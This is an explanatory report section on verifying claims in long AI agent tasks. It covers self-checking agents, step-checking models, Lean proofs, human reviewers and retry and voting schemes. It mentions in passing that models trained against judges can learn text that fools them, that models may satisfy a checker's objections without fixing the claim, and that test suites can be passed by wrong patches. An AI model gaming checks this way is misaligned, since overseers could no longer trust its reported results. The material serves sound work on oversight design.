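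Like most judges, agents that test their own work lean towards accepting it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten command-line agents. They replayed each run to the point where the agent first had a complete solution and applied the official tests. They compared the results with the agent's own checks, such as running tests it had written or inspecting its files. The agents almost always checked their work, but detected only 61.43 percent of wrong solutions.

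The last two columns below apply the formula for the accepted-claim error rate, assuming that 90 percent of claims are correct before the check.

| Checker | Wrong claims accepted | Correct claims rejected | Accepted-claim error rate | Claims sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0% | 19% |
| Language-model judge, same benchmark | 33.6% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21% |
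| AceMath-7B-RM, corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.4% | 45% |
| Ten agents checking their own work | 39% | 10% | 4.5% | 15% |

The first two rows make a gate look more effective than it would usually be for a research report, because those checkers compared answers with an answer key, and claims in a report rarely have one.

The share of accepted solutions that are correct also depends on how many were correct before the check, which varies by task. Only 51.52 percent of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were correct, because the tasks were hard and many first attempts were wrong. A check with the error rates in the last row would raise the share of correct solutions from a third to 54 percent, or from 90 percent to 95 percent. A designer therefore needs to know the system's own error rate as well as the checker's.

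The results of rule-based checking also depend on how the rules are set up. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common answer checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one. One remedy is to have a small model check only the answers that the rules reject. Doing this during training added 6 percent to the time per step.

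Judges have the opposite problem of accepting some text that contains no answer. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought process:" 80.6 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6 percent of the time. A reasoning model is unlikely to produce such text by accident, but repeated training against the judge can teach it to.

### Models trained to judge steps

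Checking thousands of steps with a general model is expensive. The alternative is a smaller model trained to check steps, often called a process reward model because such models were first used to reward good steps during training. It learns from solutions in which every step is labeled right or wrong, and what it learns depends largely on where those labels come from.

People give the best labels but are slow. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 proofs for the benchmark Hard2Verify, which took over 500 hours, or about a quarter of an hour per step.

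A cheaper method is to have a model continue the solution from a given step several times. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used eight continuations and labelled the step right if any of them reached the known final answer. This measures whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step is labelled right if one continuation repairs the mistake and reaches the answer. The method can also label a correct step wrong when the problem is too hard for the model.

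A third method is to ask a large model to judge each step. Zhang and colleagues compared all three methods by training a checker on each kind of label and testing it on ProcessBench. The checker trained on labels from continuations scored 40.1 and the one trained on a model judge's labels scored 46.5, using the same 860,000 solutions. The one trained on human labels scored 56.5 with less than a third as much data. They also trained a checker on only the solutions where the judge and the continuations agreed about the location of the error. This discarded about 60 percent of the data, but the checker did about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

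*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds this test from 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The checker must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. At least three experts had to agree on each label, and the researchers discarded about 30 percent of solutions for lack of agreement. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a checker that approves everything scores zero. As in Xie and colleagues' sample, a solution with a right answer could contain a wrong step. This was true of 3.5 percent of the grade-school solutions with a right answer and 51.8 percent of those in the hardest group.

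A checker that scores well on ProcessBench can still do poorly on harder work. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the strongest open step checkers of early 2025, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, which uses proofs written by frontier models. Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers marked nearly every step of these proofs as correct.

More recent checkers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 14 billion parameters that scores 75.8 on ProcessBench. Its input includes its own verdicts on earlier steps and the steps that come later, which helps it recognise a detour that the solution later corrects. A gate checks each step before the next one is written, so the later steps don't exist yet. The system would have to write a provisional ending before judging each step, which takes more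 computation and partly builds on the claim before checking it.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A model wrote each proof step in both ordinary language and Lean's language. If a second model judged the fault in the first step that Lean rejected to be mathematical, that step and every later one were labelled "wrong". This produced 152,000 labelled steps without human annotators. The researchers then compared small checkers with commercial models under the same instructions. The last two columns give balanced accuracy on whole proofs, for which guessing scores 50. Answers that a program could not read counted as wrong, so scores can fall below 50.

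| Checker | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without extra training | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on human labels | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |

On short solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on human labels comes within two points of Claude Fable 5.1. On olympiad proofs it is 28 points behind, and it accepted about 79 percent of the proofs when only 30 percent were correct. Training on Lean labels narrows the gap on proofs but loses most of the gain on ProcessBench, partly because the two sets of labels differ on missing justifications. A small trained checker is therefore a sensible choice for checking many steps that resemble its training data, but the large general models of 2026 are better for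 unfamiliar or difficult steps.

### Running code, recomputing and looking things up

An ordinary program can settle some claims without judging how convincing they look. A calculator can confirm with very little compute that 15 × $25,000 − $300,000 is $75,000, but it cannot detect that the 15 is wrong. Something else has to check the inputs and the choice of formula.

Tests of computer code are similarly limited because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. When researchers expanded the tests of a well-known programming benchmark 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19 to 29 percent. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker allowed repeated attempts was able, on 28.5 percent of sampled software tasks, to find a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

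Model-written tests meant to fill such gaps can introduce the opposite error. They were defective 61.9 percent of the time and rejected the correct patch. The low detection rate of Luo and colleagues' agents suggests another reason to get tests from elsewhere. An agent that has misunderstood the task can easily write a test with the same misunderstanding. Tests from a specification or from the user are harder to obtain but do not depend on the agent's understanding of the task.

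For facts, the equivalent of running the code is looking up the source. Checking from a language model's memory is riskier because, although the model can often recognise a fact it can't recall, it may also accept an outdated one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then on changed answers. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but often accepted both the old and new answers when asked whether a particular answer was correct. A gate that relied on such a model's memory could pass an outdated price or regulation.

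Looking up the source avoids relying on memory, but a model usually still has to compare the claim with the text. *When Verification Fails* (2026) describes models that accept a claim after checking only its most noticeable part. A model could easily make this mistake with the battery claim, because the figure of 15 years does appear in the manufacturer's documents. The checker should have to quote the passage and confirm the object, the number and the unit separately. It will still pass a claim that accurately repeats an error in the source.

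### Translating a step into logic

Some claims are inferences that no calculation or document can settle directly. If the steps are precise enough, a model can translate them into formal logic for a solver to check, as LogicTrack does. VeriCoT (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to legal and biomedical questions as well as logic puzzles. For each step, a model writes a formula and looks for premises in the source text, in earlier steps or in common knowledge. A solver then tests whether the formula follows from those premises or contradicts them. A step fails if it contradicts what came before, if no acceptable premises support it, or if the model can't express it in the logic.

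In the bus example, the premises would be that the battery lasts 15 years, that the bus lasts 15 years, and that a battery needs replacing only if the bus outlasts it. The solver would correctly confirm that no second battery is needed. Because the first premise is now written out beside its supposed source, another checker can compare the two.

The weak point is the translation, because the solver checks only the formula. A model that drops a condition while translating can turn an invalid step into a valid formula, or the reverse. Many useful claims are also hard to formalize. For example, "the saving justifies the risk" cannot be formalized until someone decides how much risk a given saving justifies.

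### What a Lean proof settles

Lean goes further because it can express almost all of modern mathematics. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the definitions and axioms. The result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, or on how plausible it looks.

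The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026, both with Lean versions. The question had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but has no minus signs, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

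A long proof of this kind is very hard for the other checkers. It comes from a very strong generator, whose mistakes are the hardest to spot, and one false step would invalidate the result. Once the kernel accepts the Lean version, readers don't need to search for that step. They only need to check the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses, and any axioms beyond the standard ones.

Those still need reading, because Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If a definition mistakenly limited the number of operations to a fixed constant instead of a polynomial, the theorem would be almost trivial, since a fixed number of operations can't use every entry of a large matrix. Lean would accept the proof, but the result would have no bearing on VP and VNP.

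Such mismatches are common in less prominent work. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 faults, including statements that were vacuously true and others that nobody could prove. In another system, a model translated answers into Lean before proving them. Only 84.5 percent of the answers the system accepted were correct, because some of the proofs were valid but proved the wrong statement.

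A failed Lean check is weaker evidence than a successful one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 99 of their proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs that had passed both Lean and a check that the formal version matched the wording. It found no error in 20 of the 47 that had failed, mostly because sound mathematics had been paired with faulty Lean code. They later removed the types of failure most prone to this problem. A gate that treated every Lean failure as a wrong claim would reject much correct reasoning, so it should first check whether the fault lies in the argument or in the translation.

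### Matching claims to checkers

A long task usually contains several kinds of claim, so one gate may need several checkers. The table gives a reasonable first choice for each kind.

| Kind of claim | Checker | What can still be wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact or figure from a document | Look up the passage and have a model compare each detail | The source, or a condition the model skipped | A search and a model call |
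| A calculation | Recompute it with a program | The inputs or the choice of formula | Almost nothing |
| The behaviour of code | Run tests that the coding agent did not write | Cases that no test covers | Writing good tests |
| Something visible in an image | Ask a fresh session about one detail, with the answer hidden | The model may misread the image the same way again | Several model calls |
| An inference from explicit rules | Translate it into logic and run a solver | The premises or the translation | Model calls for the translation |
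| A mathematical theorem | Check a formal proof in Lean | The formal statement or its definitions | Writing the formal proof |
| Many routine steps in informal mathematics | A small model trained to judge steps | Problems unlike its training data | Labelled data and training |
| A difficult step in an informal argument | A strong model other than the one that wrote it | A consistent argument built on an early oversight | A long model call |
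| A recommendation or a judgement of value | Check its factual premises as above, then ask a person | The weight given to each consideration | A person's time |

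## Putting a person at the gate

A person's time costs far more than a model call, so it should go to claims where a person can do something that a program or a second model can't. A person can get evidence from outside the system, as Wilke did by measuring the shelf bracket to find its true dimensions. A person may also know something that nobody wrote down. The city's depot manager might remember that an earlier batch of electric buses needed new batteries after seven winters, and would immediately doubt a claim of 15 years. A person can also have the authority to stop the work, for example by refusing to sign the contract. A reviewer who sees only the agent's own text, and whose job is to keep things moving, has none of these advantages.

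*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examines how one scientist and a team of AI agents divided the work in three experiments on nanoparticle films at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. Over more than 50 active hours, the agents operated the instrument, analysed the measurements and chose where to measure next, while the scientist set the goals and changed them along the way. Language models then read the full transcripts and recorded who had proposed, decided and corrected what.

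Across the three experiments, 59 to 68 percent of error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions drew on another participant's input. That participant could be the scientist or another agent, so these figures don't measure the scientist's contribution separately. The audit relied on corrections in the transcripts, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Luthra and colleagues ran no experiment without the scientist, so their results don't show whether the agents would have done as well alone.

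### A false report about a ship

In September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN how a chatbot's mistake nearly led to a military operation. It happened that spring, during the war with Iran. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) and Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) both summarise CNN's account, which runs as follows:

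1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to assess the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.
2. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military.
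3. US forces prepared to intercept and board the ship.
4. Shortly before the operation, officials looked into the report. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

The story rests on four anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a passage in which all four describe plans to intercept the ship, but only two say that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and only two say that planes were in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says that CNN could not learn what the cargo really was.

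The analyst was already a person at the gate, with the first chance to check the chatbot's answer, and let a wrong claim through. The published accounts don't say whether the analyst compared the answer with the manifest, or whether anyone else reviewed the report before it went out. We therefore can't tell whether those checks failed or never happened.

Rewriting the finding as a standard report probably made the error harder to spot, because officials didn't learn of the chatbot's role until they investigated. With a note on the claim, such as "identified by a chatbot, not yet compared with the manifest", every later reader would have known what still needed checking.

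The late check worked because the officials looked into how the report had been produced while there was still time to call off the operation. The accounts don't include their reason for looking. It may have been a routine step or a lucky suspicion, so the case is weak evidence that the military had a dependable gate. CNN's sources also said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. They warned that pressure to work faster could lead analysts to accept AI conclusions without enough checking.

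### Why reviewers stop checking

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way AI agents are now designed wears down the abilities a reviewer needs. They start by arguing that an agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. People who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

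People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. Fluent text makes agreement even easier. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In another study they cite, experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

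Skill also fades with disuse. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must still step in when something unusual goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work during training, tired reviewers could end up rewarding confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later systems could produce more of them.

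Each part of this argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper with no new experiment. Some of the paper's evidence comes from older kinds of automation, and some from programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. The feedback loop in training that the paper describes is possible, but no one has measured it.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas people using an agent are expected to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say that explanations can be wrong and that no interface can fully make up for fatigue after a long session. A third is that well-aligned systems will not need oversight. They reply that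 this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

The claim about skill is the least settled, because people can also learn from working with AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which people had AI help during training, during the task itself, during both or not at all. Average accuracy was 67.8 percent without any help and 81.3 percent with help in both phases. People who had help only in training did the task alone, yet their recall (the share of actual cases found) was 74.7 percent, slightly higher than the 70.6 percent for people who had help only during the task. They evidently retained some of what they learned from the AI. The result doesn't show what happens to an expert who relies on AI for years.

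### How often people catch errors in AI reasoning

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested 125 undergraduates on AI-written solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Each student judged ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, and had to point to the wrong step. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats.

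| Format | Correct verdict | Wrong step found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 seconds |
| Text in highlighted segments, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 seconds |
| Steps written like computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 seconds |
| Graph linking each value to the ones it came from | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 seconds |

Students did significantly better with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, though the differences in time could be due to chance. The verdict scores are less impressive than they look because nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90 percent. Finding the wrong step is a better test, and students reading plain text failed to find it about a third of the time, even though the mathematics was well below their level. The study provides little evidence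 about false rejections, since each student saw only one correct solution.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured both kinds of error. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning and write each solution in six formats. They planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people then looked for errors and said which format they liked best.

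| Format | Wrong step found | False alarms on correct reasoning | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a majority-vote score | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

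The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was one of the worst for finding errors. The format that most people chose as best for critical evaluation, a series of smaller problems, produced the most false alarms. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so these figures are rough, and the gap between 7.7 and 20.8 percent amounts to about three people.

Plain text did worst in the first study and best in the second. The most likely explanation is that the studies varied different things. In the first, every format presented the same reasoning, and the interactive ones kept the problem in view and made it easier to trace each number. In the second, each format came from a different prompt, so the wording and level of detail differed too. Structure may help reviewers when it shows where a number came from but hinder them when it only adds more to read.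 Designers should therefore test formats by counting the errors reviewers catch rather than asking which format they like.

AI can also help the reviewer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 points, from about 88 to about 94 percent, and cut the time they spent on each requirement by over 25 percent. They also made 62 percent fewer errors about a debt's balance at the time the lender wrote it off. Their task was close to that of a person at a gate, since they were comparing specific claims with documents.

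An average like this can hide the effect of the assistant's mistakes. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) found that AI help made people more accurate at testing video games, but the AI's mistakes made them perform worse. Giving testers detailed background knowledge reduced the damage, although the same knowledge without AI help brought no significant gain.

The form of the help matters a great deal in such cases. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people choosing which legal provision applied to illegal online content. Some received "evaluative" assistance, which generally means setting out the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, they had about 11 times the odds of choosing correctly compared with people who saw a conventional explanation. If 30 percent of people chose correctly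 with the conventional explanation, about 82 percent would do so with evaluative assistance. The estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval would run from 65 to 92 percent in this example. People were also much more likely to be misled when the AI's answer was nearly right than when it was far off.

### Designing the review

A claim is still worth a person's time only if the loss a check could prevent outweighs the effort of checking. Programs should first check whatever needs no judgement, such as sums. The person should then review claims that the conclusion depends on and that evidence outside the agent's text can settle, along with any irreversible action. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and presenting it for review as a batch, so that the reviewer is interrupted less often. At a gate, the batch should end before the next round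 begins.

The reviewer needs to see the evidence itself. For the battery claim, that is the relevant page of the manufacturer's documents, not the agent's summary of it. The screen should also show the claim's direct premises and who or what produced the claim. An argument for the claim is less useful because it encourages the reviewer to agree before looking at anything else.

Where possible, the reviewer should answer before seeing the model's answer. For example, a reviewer asked "How many years do the documents give for the battery?" types 8, and a program compares this with the agent's 15. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment, and it also records what the reviewer thought independently. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, hiding the first answer did little for the medical models, which usually repeated their own mistakes, but a person has not already made the model's mistake.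 The method suits claims with short answers. It doesn't help with a long argument whose flaw no reviewer can find, and it takes effort that people may resent. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

Planted errors can reveal whether a reviewer is still checking or just approving out of habit. If a careful reviewer catches each planted error with probability c, the chance of missing k in a row is

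(1 − c)ᵏ.

If a careful reviewer catches each planted error with probability c = 0.8, they would miss three in a row less than 1 percent of the time, so three misses are a strong sign of routine approval. The planted errors must be believable. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used errors that an AI might make by misreading a task or overgeneralising, not obvious blunders. The system also has to remove each planted claim after the review, whatever the reviewer decides, or the test will introduce the kind of error it is meant to detect.

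Catching planted errors is weaker evidence of how well a reviewer checks than missing them, because natural errors may be harder to see. The test should also include a few claims known to be correct, since a reviewer who expects planted errors may start rejecting everything.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. They admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to rate employees, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better. Other remedies don't depend on monitoring. Reviewers can regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep up their skills. They should not benefit from approving the work or have to meet a target for how many claims they process.

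### One hour of review

Suppose an agent working on the city's bus question produces 300 claims in a day that pass an automatic gate. At the error rates from the earlier three-round example, 2.3 percent of them, or about seven, are wrong.

The students in the mathematics study needed about a minute per solution and had nothing to look up. Opening a document, finding the passage and recording an answer might take four minutes per claim. At that rate, a reviewer could check 15 claims in an hour and would need 20 hours to check all 300.

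Three of the 15 claims can be planted errors, and the other 12 can be real claims that the recommendation depends on. If these 12 have the average error rate, they will contain 0.27 wrong claims per session. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors will find 0.22 of them per session, or one every four or five sessions. If the reviewer also rejects 5 percent of correct claims, there will be about 0.6 false rejections per session, nearly three for every real error found. When a real claim is rejected, its source should therefore be checked again before the agent redoes any work.

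If the hour of review costs $100 and we ignore the cost of false rejections, the review saves money when the average error it catches would have cost more than about $460. The battery error would have cost the city $1.8 million. But no person will check the other 288 claims, which still contain six or seven errors.

Choosing claims that the conclusion depends on makes each caught error more valuable, but it doesn't increase the number caught. To catch more errors, the designer has to find claims that are more likely to be wrong, perhaps those on which two automatic checkers disagree. If 10 percent of the selected claims were wrong instead of 2.3 percent, the reviewer would catch about one error per session in the same hour.

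## Accepting, retrying and withdrawing claims

A gate also needs rules for handling refused claims and accepted claims that later turn out to be false. In the earlier 20-claim chain, each claim is right 95 percent of the time, and 36 percent of chains are free of error. Suppose a checker catches 70 percent of wrong claims and passes 95 percent of right ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it passes 150 of the 500 wrong ones and 9,025 of the 9,500 right ones, so 150 of the 9,175 accepted claims, or 1.6 percent, are wrong. If the system redoes every refused claim until a version passes, the share of error-free chains doubles to about 72 percent. This takes only about 22 attempts for 20 claims.

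A 95 percent chance that all 20 claims are right would require a much better checker, with an error rate among accepted claims below 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or 0.26 percent. If the checker still passed 95 percent of right claims, it would need to catch over 95 percent of wrong ones. A stricter checker could also meet the target by rejecting more claims, both right and wrong. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2 percent of corrupted answers and rejected 39 percent of correct ones. If it did as well on these claims, it would meet the target, but getting 20 accepted claims would take about 35 attempts.

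### What retries can do

Real systems limit the number of retries. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a system that tries each step up to R times, keeps the first candidate that passes, and abandons the whole task if none does. Let r be the highest chance that the checker refuses a candidate, right or wrong, and let a be the highest accepted-claim error rate at any step. Then, for N steps,

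chain reliability ≥ [(1 − rᴿ)(1 − a)]ᴺ.

The checker rejects all R candidates with probability at most rᴿ, so the first bracket is the chance that the step produces an accepted claim. The second is the chance that this claim is right. R appears only in the first bracket, so retries make the chain less likely to stall but don't make accepted claims more accurate. Each attempt is a new draw with the same odds, so a candidate that passes on the ninth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first.

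The table applies this to the 20-claim chain, assuming that the checker refuses 8.25 percent of candidates throughout, even after an error.

| Attempts allowed per claim | Finishes with every claim right | Finishes with a wrong claim | Stops unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 5% | 82% |
| 2 | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| 3 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% |

Whatever the retry limit, 28 percent of the chains that finish contain a wrong claim. Extra retries let more chains finish, but a user who sees only finished work would notice no improvement in its accuracy.

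Liu and colleagues give an example with 100 steps and invented rates. The checker refuses half of all candidates, 0.02 percent of accepted claims are wrong, and the system may try each step 12 times. All 12 attempts fail once in 4,096 steps, so reliability is at least

[(1 − 1/4096)(1 − 0.0002)]¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.976 × 0.980 ≈ 0.957.

With a limit of 12 attempts per step, the system must reserve 1,200 attempts, but on average it uses fewer than 200 because each step takes about two. Twelve is the smallest limit that guarantees 95 percent. A limit of 11 guarantees 93 percent, and a limit of 8 guarantees only 66 percent. No limit can guarantee more than 98 percent, because more retries don't remove errors that were already accepted.

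In general, some finite limit can guarantee a failure rate of d or less only if

a < 1 − (1 − d)^(1/N),

which is roughly d/N. A chain five times as long therefore needs an accepted-claim error rate about five times lower. This is a worst-case guarantee, for chains in which nothing later repairs a wrong claim. Rahman and colleagues' software agents, which usually recovered from their mistakes, could succeed with a less accurate gate.

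Requiring the system to stop when a step's attempts run out also limits wasted work. After a false acceptance, the chain may reach a step where the checker rejects nearly everything. Under this rule, the system uses up its attempts at that step and stops. If it continued, it could do the same at every later step and use all 1,200 attempts.

### Experiments that leave the theorem untested

Liu and colleagues also ran experiments, which they say do not directly test their guarantees. Eight reasoning models worked on 250 pairs of mathematics problems, attempting the first problem in each pair before the second. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2 percent of the time when they saw nothing from the first, 57.2 percent when they saw its answer, and 58.3 percent when they also saw its reasoning.

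This result is weak evidence for reusing accepted work because the second problem never depended on the first. A proper test would need long chains of dependent steps. The instructions also changed along with the context, which may explain much of the difference. The procedure kept several first answers instead of one, continued with fallback answers when its selection rule found none, and counted a success even if the first answer was wrong. Nobody checked individual steps or measured how often accepted claims were wrong.

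Their arithmetic experiment is more useful for setting a retry limit. Models answered each problem 32 times. A small DeepSeek model got three-digit additions in base 7 right on the first attempt only 8 percent of the time, but solved 98 percent of them at least once. It never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits. Retries can overcome a low success rate caused by bad luck, but not one caused by inability. Even when one of the 32 answers is right, retrying helps only if the gate's checker can recognise that answer.

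### Accepting an answer by vote

Extra attempts can lower the accepted-claim error rate if the system compares them with one another. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a system called MAKER. It asks a model the same question in separate sessions and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to a single rival, the accepted answer is right with probability

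pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ].

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that does not reason at length. It required a lead of three votes and got every move right.

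Under the formula, a small lead is enough. Meyerson and colleagues found error rates of around one in 1,000 in all but the longest responses. At that rate, a system without voting would have practically no chance of completing a million moves. A lead of two would raise the chance to 35 percent. A lead of three would cut the error rate per move to about one in a billion and raise the chance to 99.9 percent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Most moves needed no more than three votes, so the run took a little over three million accepted responses.

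MAKER also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, and requested a new one instead of trying to repair it. Roughly one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, but such responses were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer moves. Coinciding errors are the main danger to voting because the formula assumes that votes are independent. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

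Several features of the puzzle suited this method:

- The prompt gave the model the full strategy, so it only had to carry out one move.
- Each session needed to know only the current position and the previous move, so a long history could not confuse it.
- Every position had one right answer, and a program could tell whether two answers matched exactly.
- Moves were about equally hard, and adding disks did not noticeably raise the error rate.
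- Errors were largely independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times.

An ordinary program could have solved the puzzle too. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to study how well a system can control errors over many steps, and they leave for future work tasks that require the model to find its own strategy.

The bus question has few of these features. If the layout of the manufacturer's table leads a model to read the 15 years as the battery's lifetime, separate sessions will tend to make the same mistake. When each vote is right only 40 percent of the time, a lead of three selects the right answer just 23 percent of the time, so voting makes the result worse. Recommendations are also hard to count as votes, because two reports can agree on buying the buses and disagree on every reason. (Asking a checker several times about one claim is a different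 method, with its own problem of shared errors.)

### What to do after a refusal

The simplest response to a refused claim is to try again in a fresh session that contains the accepted claims but not the refused one. This avoids the harm that Sinha and colleagues found when models read their own earlier mistakes, and it comes closest to the independent attempts that the theorem assumes. It works well if the first failure was due to chance.

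Retrying can do harm if the model always gets the claim wrong. Suppose that each claim in the 20-claim chain has a 5 percent chance of being one the model can never get right, and that the model always gets the others right. First-attempt accuracy is still 95 percent. But when the checker rejects a wrong claim, the model's next version is also wrong, and if the checker judges each version independently, each has a 30 percent chance of passing. The chance that a wrong version passes is 66 percent within three attempts and 83 percent within five, the limit in Wilke's engineering system. With unlimited retries, every such claim eventually passes, and chain reliability falls from 72 percent to 36 percent, the same as with no gate.

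The theorem still holds here, because it requires a to cover the worst step, and every accepted version of an impossible claim is wrong. An average error rate measured on a mixture of easy and impossible claims would be falsely reassuring. The designer should therefore treat repeated refusals as a warning. In this example, a claim that the checker has refused once has a 42 percent chance of being one the model can't get right, and after two refusals the chance is 91 percent. Allowing one retry raises the accepted-claim error rate from 1.6 to 2.6 percent, but cuts the share of claims finally refused from 8 to 3 percent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to handle refused claims another way.

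One such way is to retry with feedback, as LogicTrack does when it reports what failed to the model. Feedback can correct a mistake that would otherwise recur. "The page gives separate figures for the bus and the battery" would probably fix the 15-year error. "This claim failed, try again" might only produce the same claim in more confident wording. Feedback also changes the chance of success from one attempt to the next, so Liu and colleagues' limit on expected work no longer applies. In their worst case, the model fails every attempt but the last at every step. The model may also learn from the objections how to satisfy the checker without correcting the claim. Testing the final version with a checker whose objections the model has not seen would reduce this risk.

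If a different prompt doesn't help, the system can escalate the claim to another model, a program or a person. It should pass on the source and all the refused versions, since three identical refused answers suggest a different problem from three conflicting ones. If none of these is available, the system can continue with work that doesn't depend on the claim, or stop. These responses assume that the refused claim itself is wrong. If a premise is wrong instead, the system must work out how far to go back and then roll back to that point.

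### Finding where an error began

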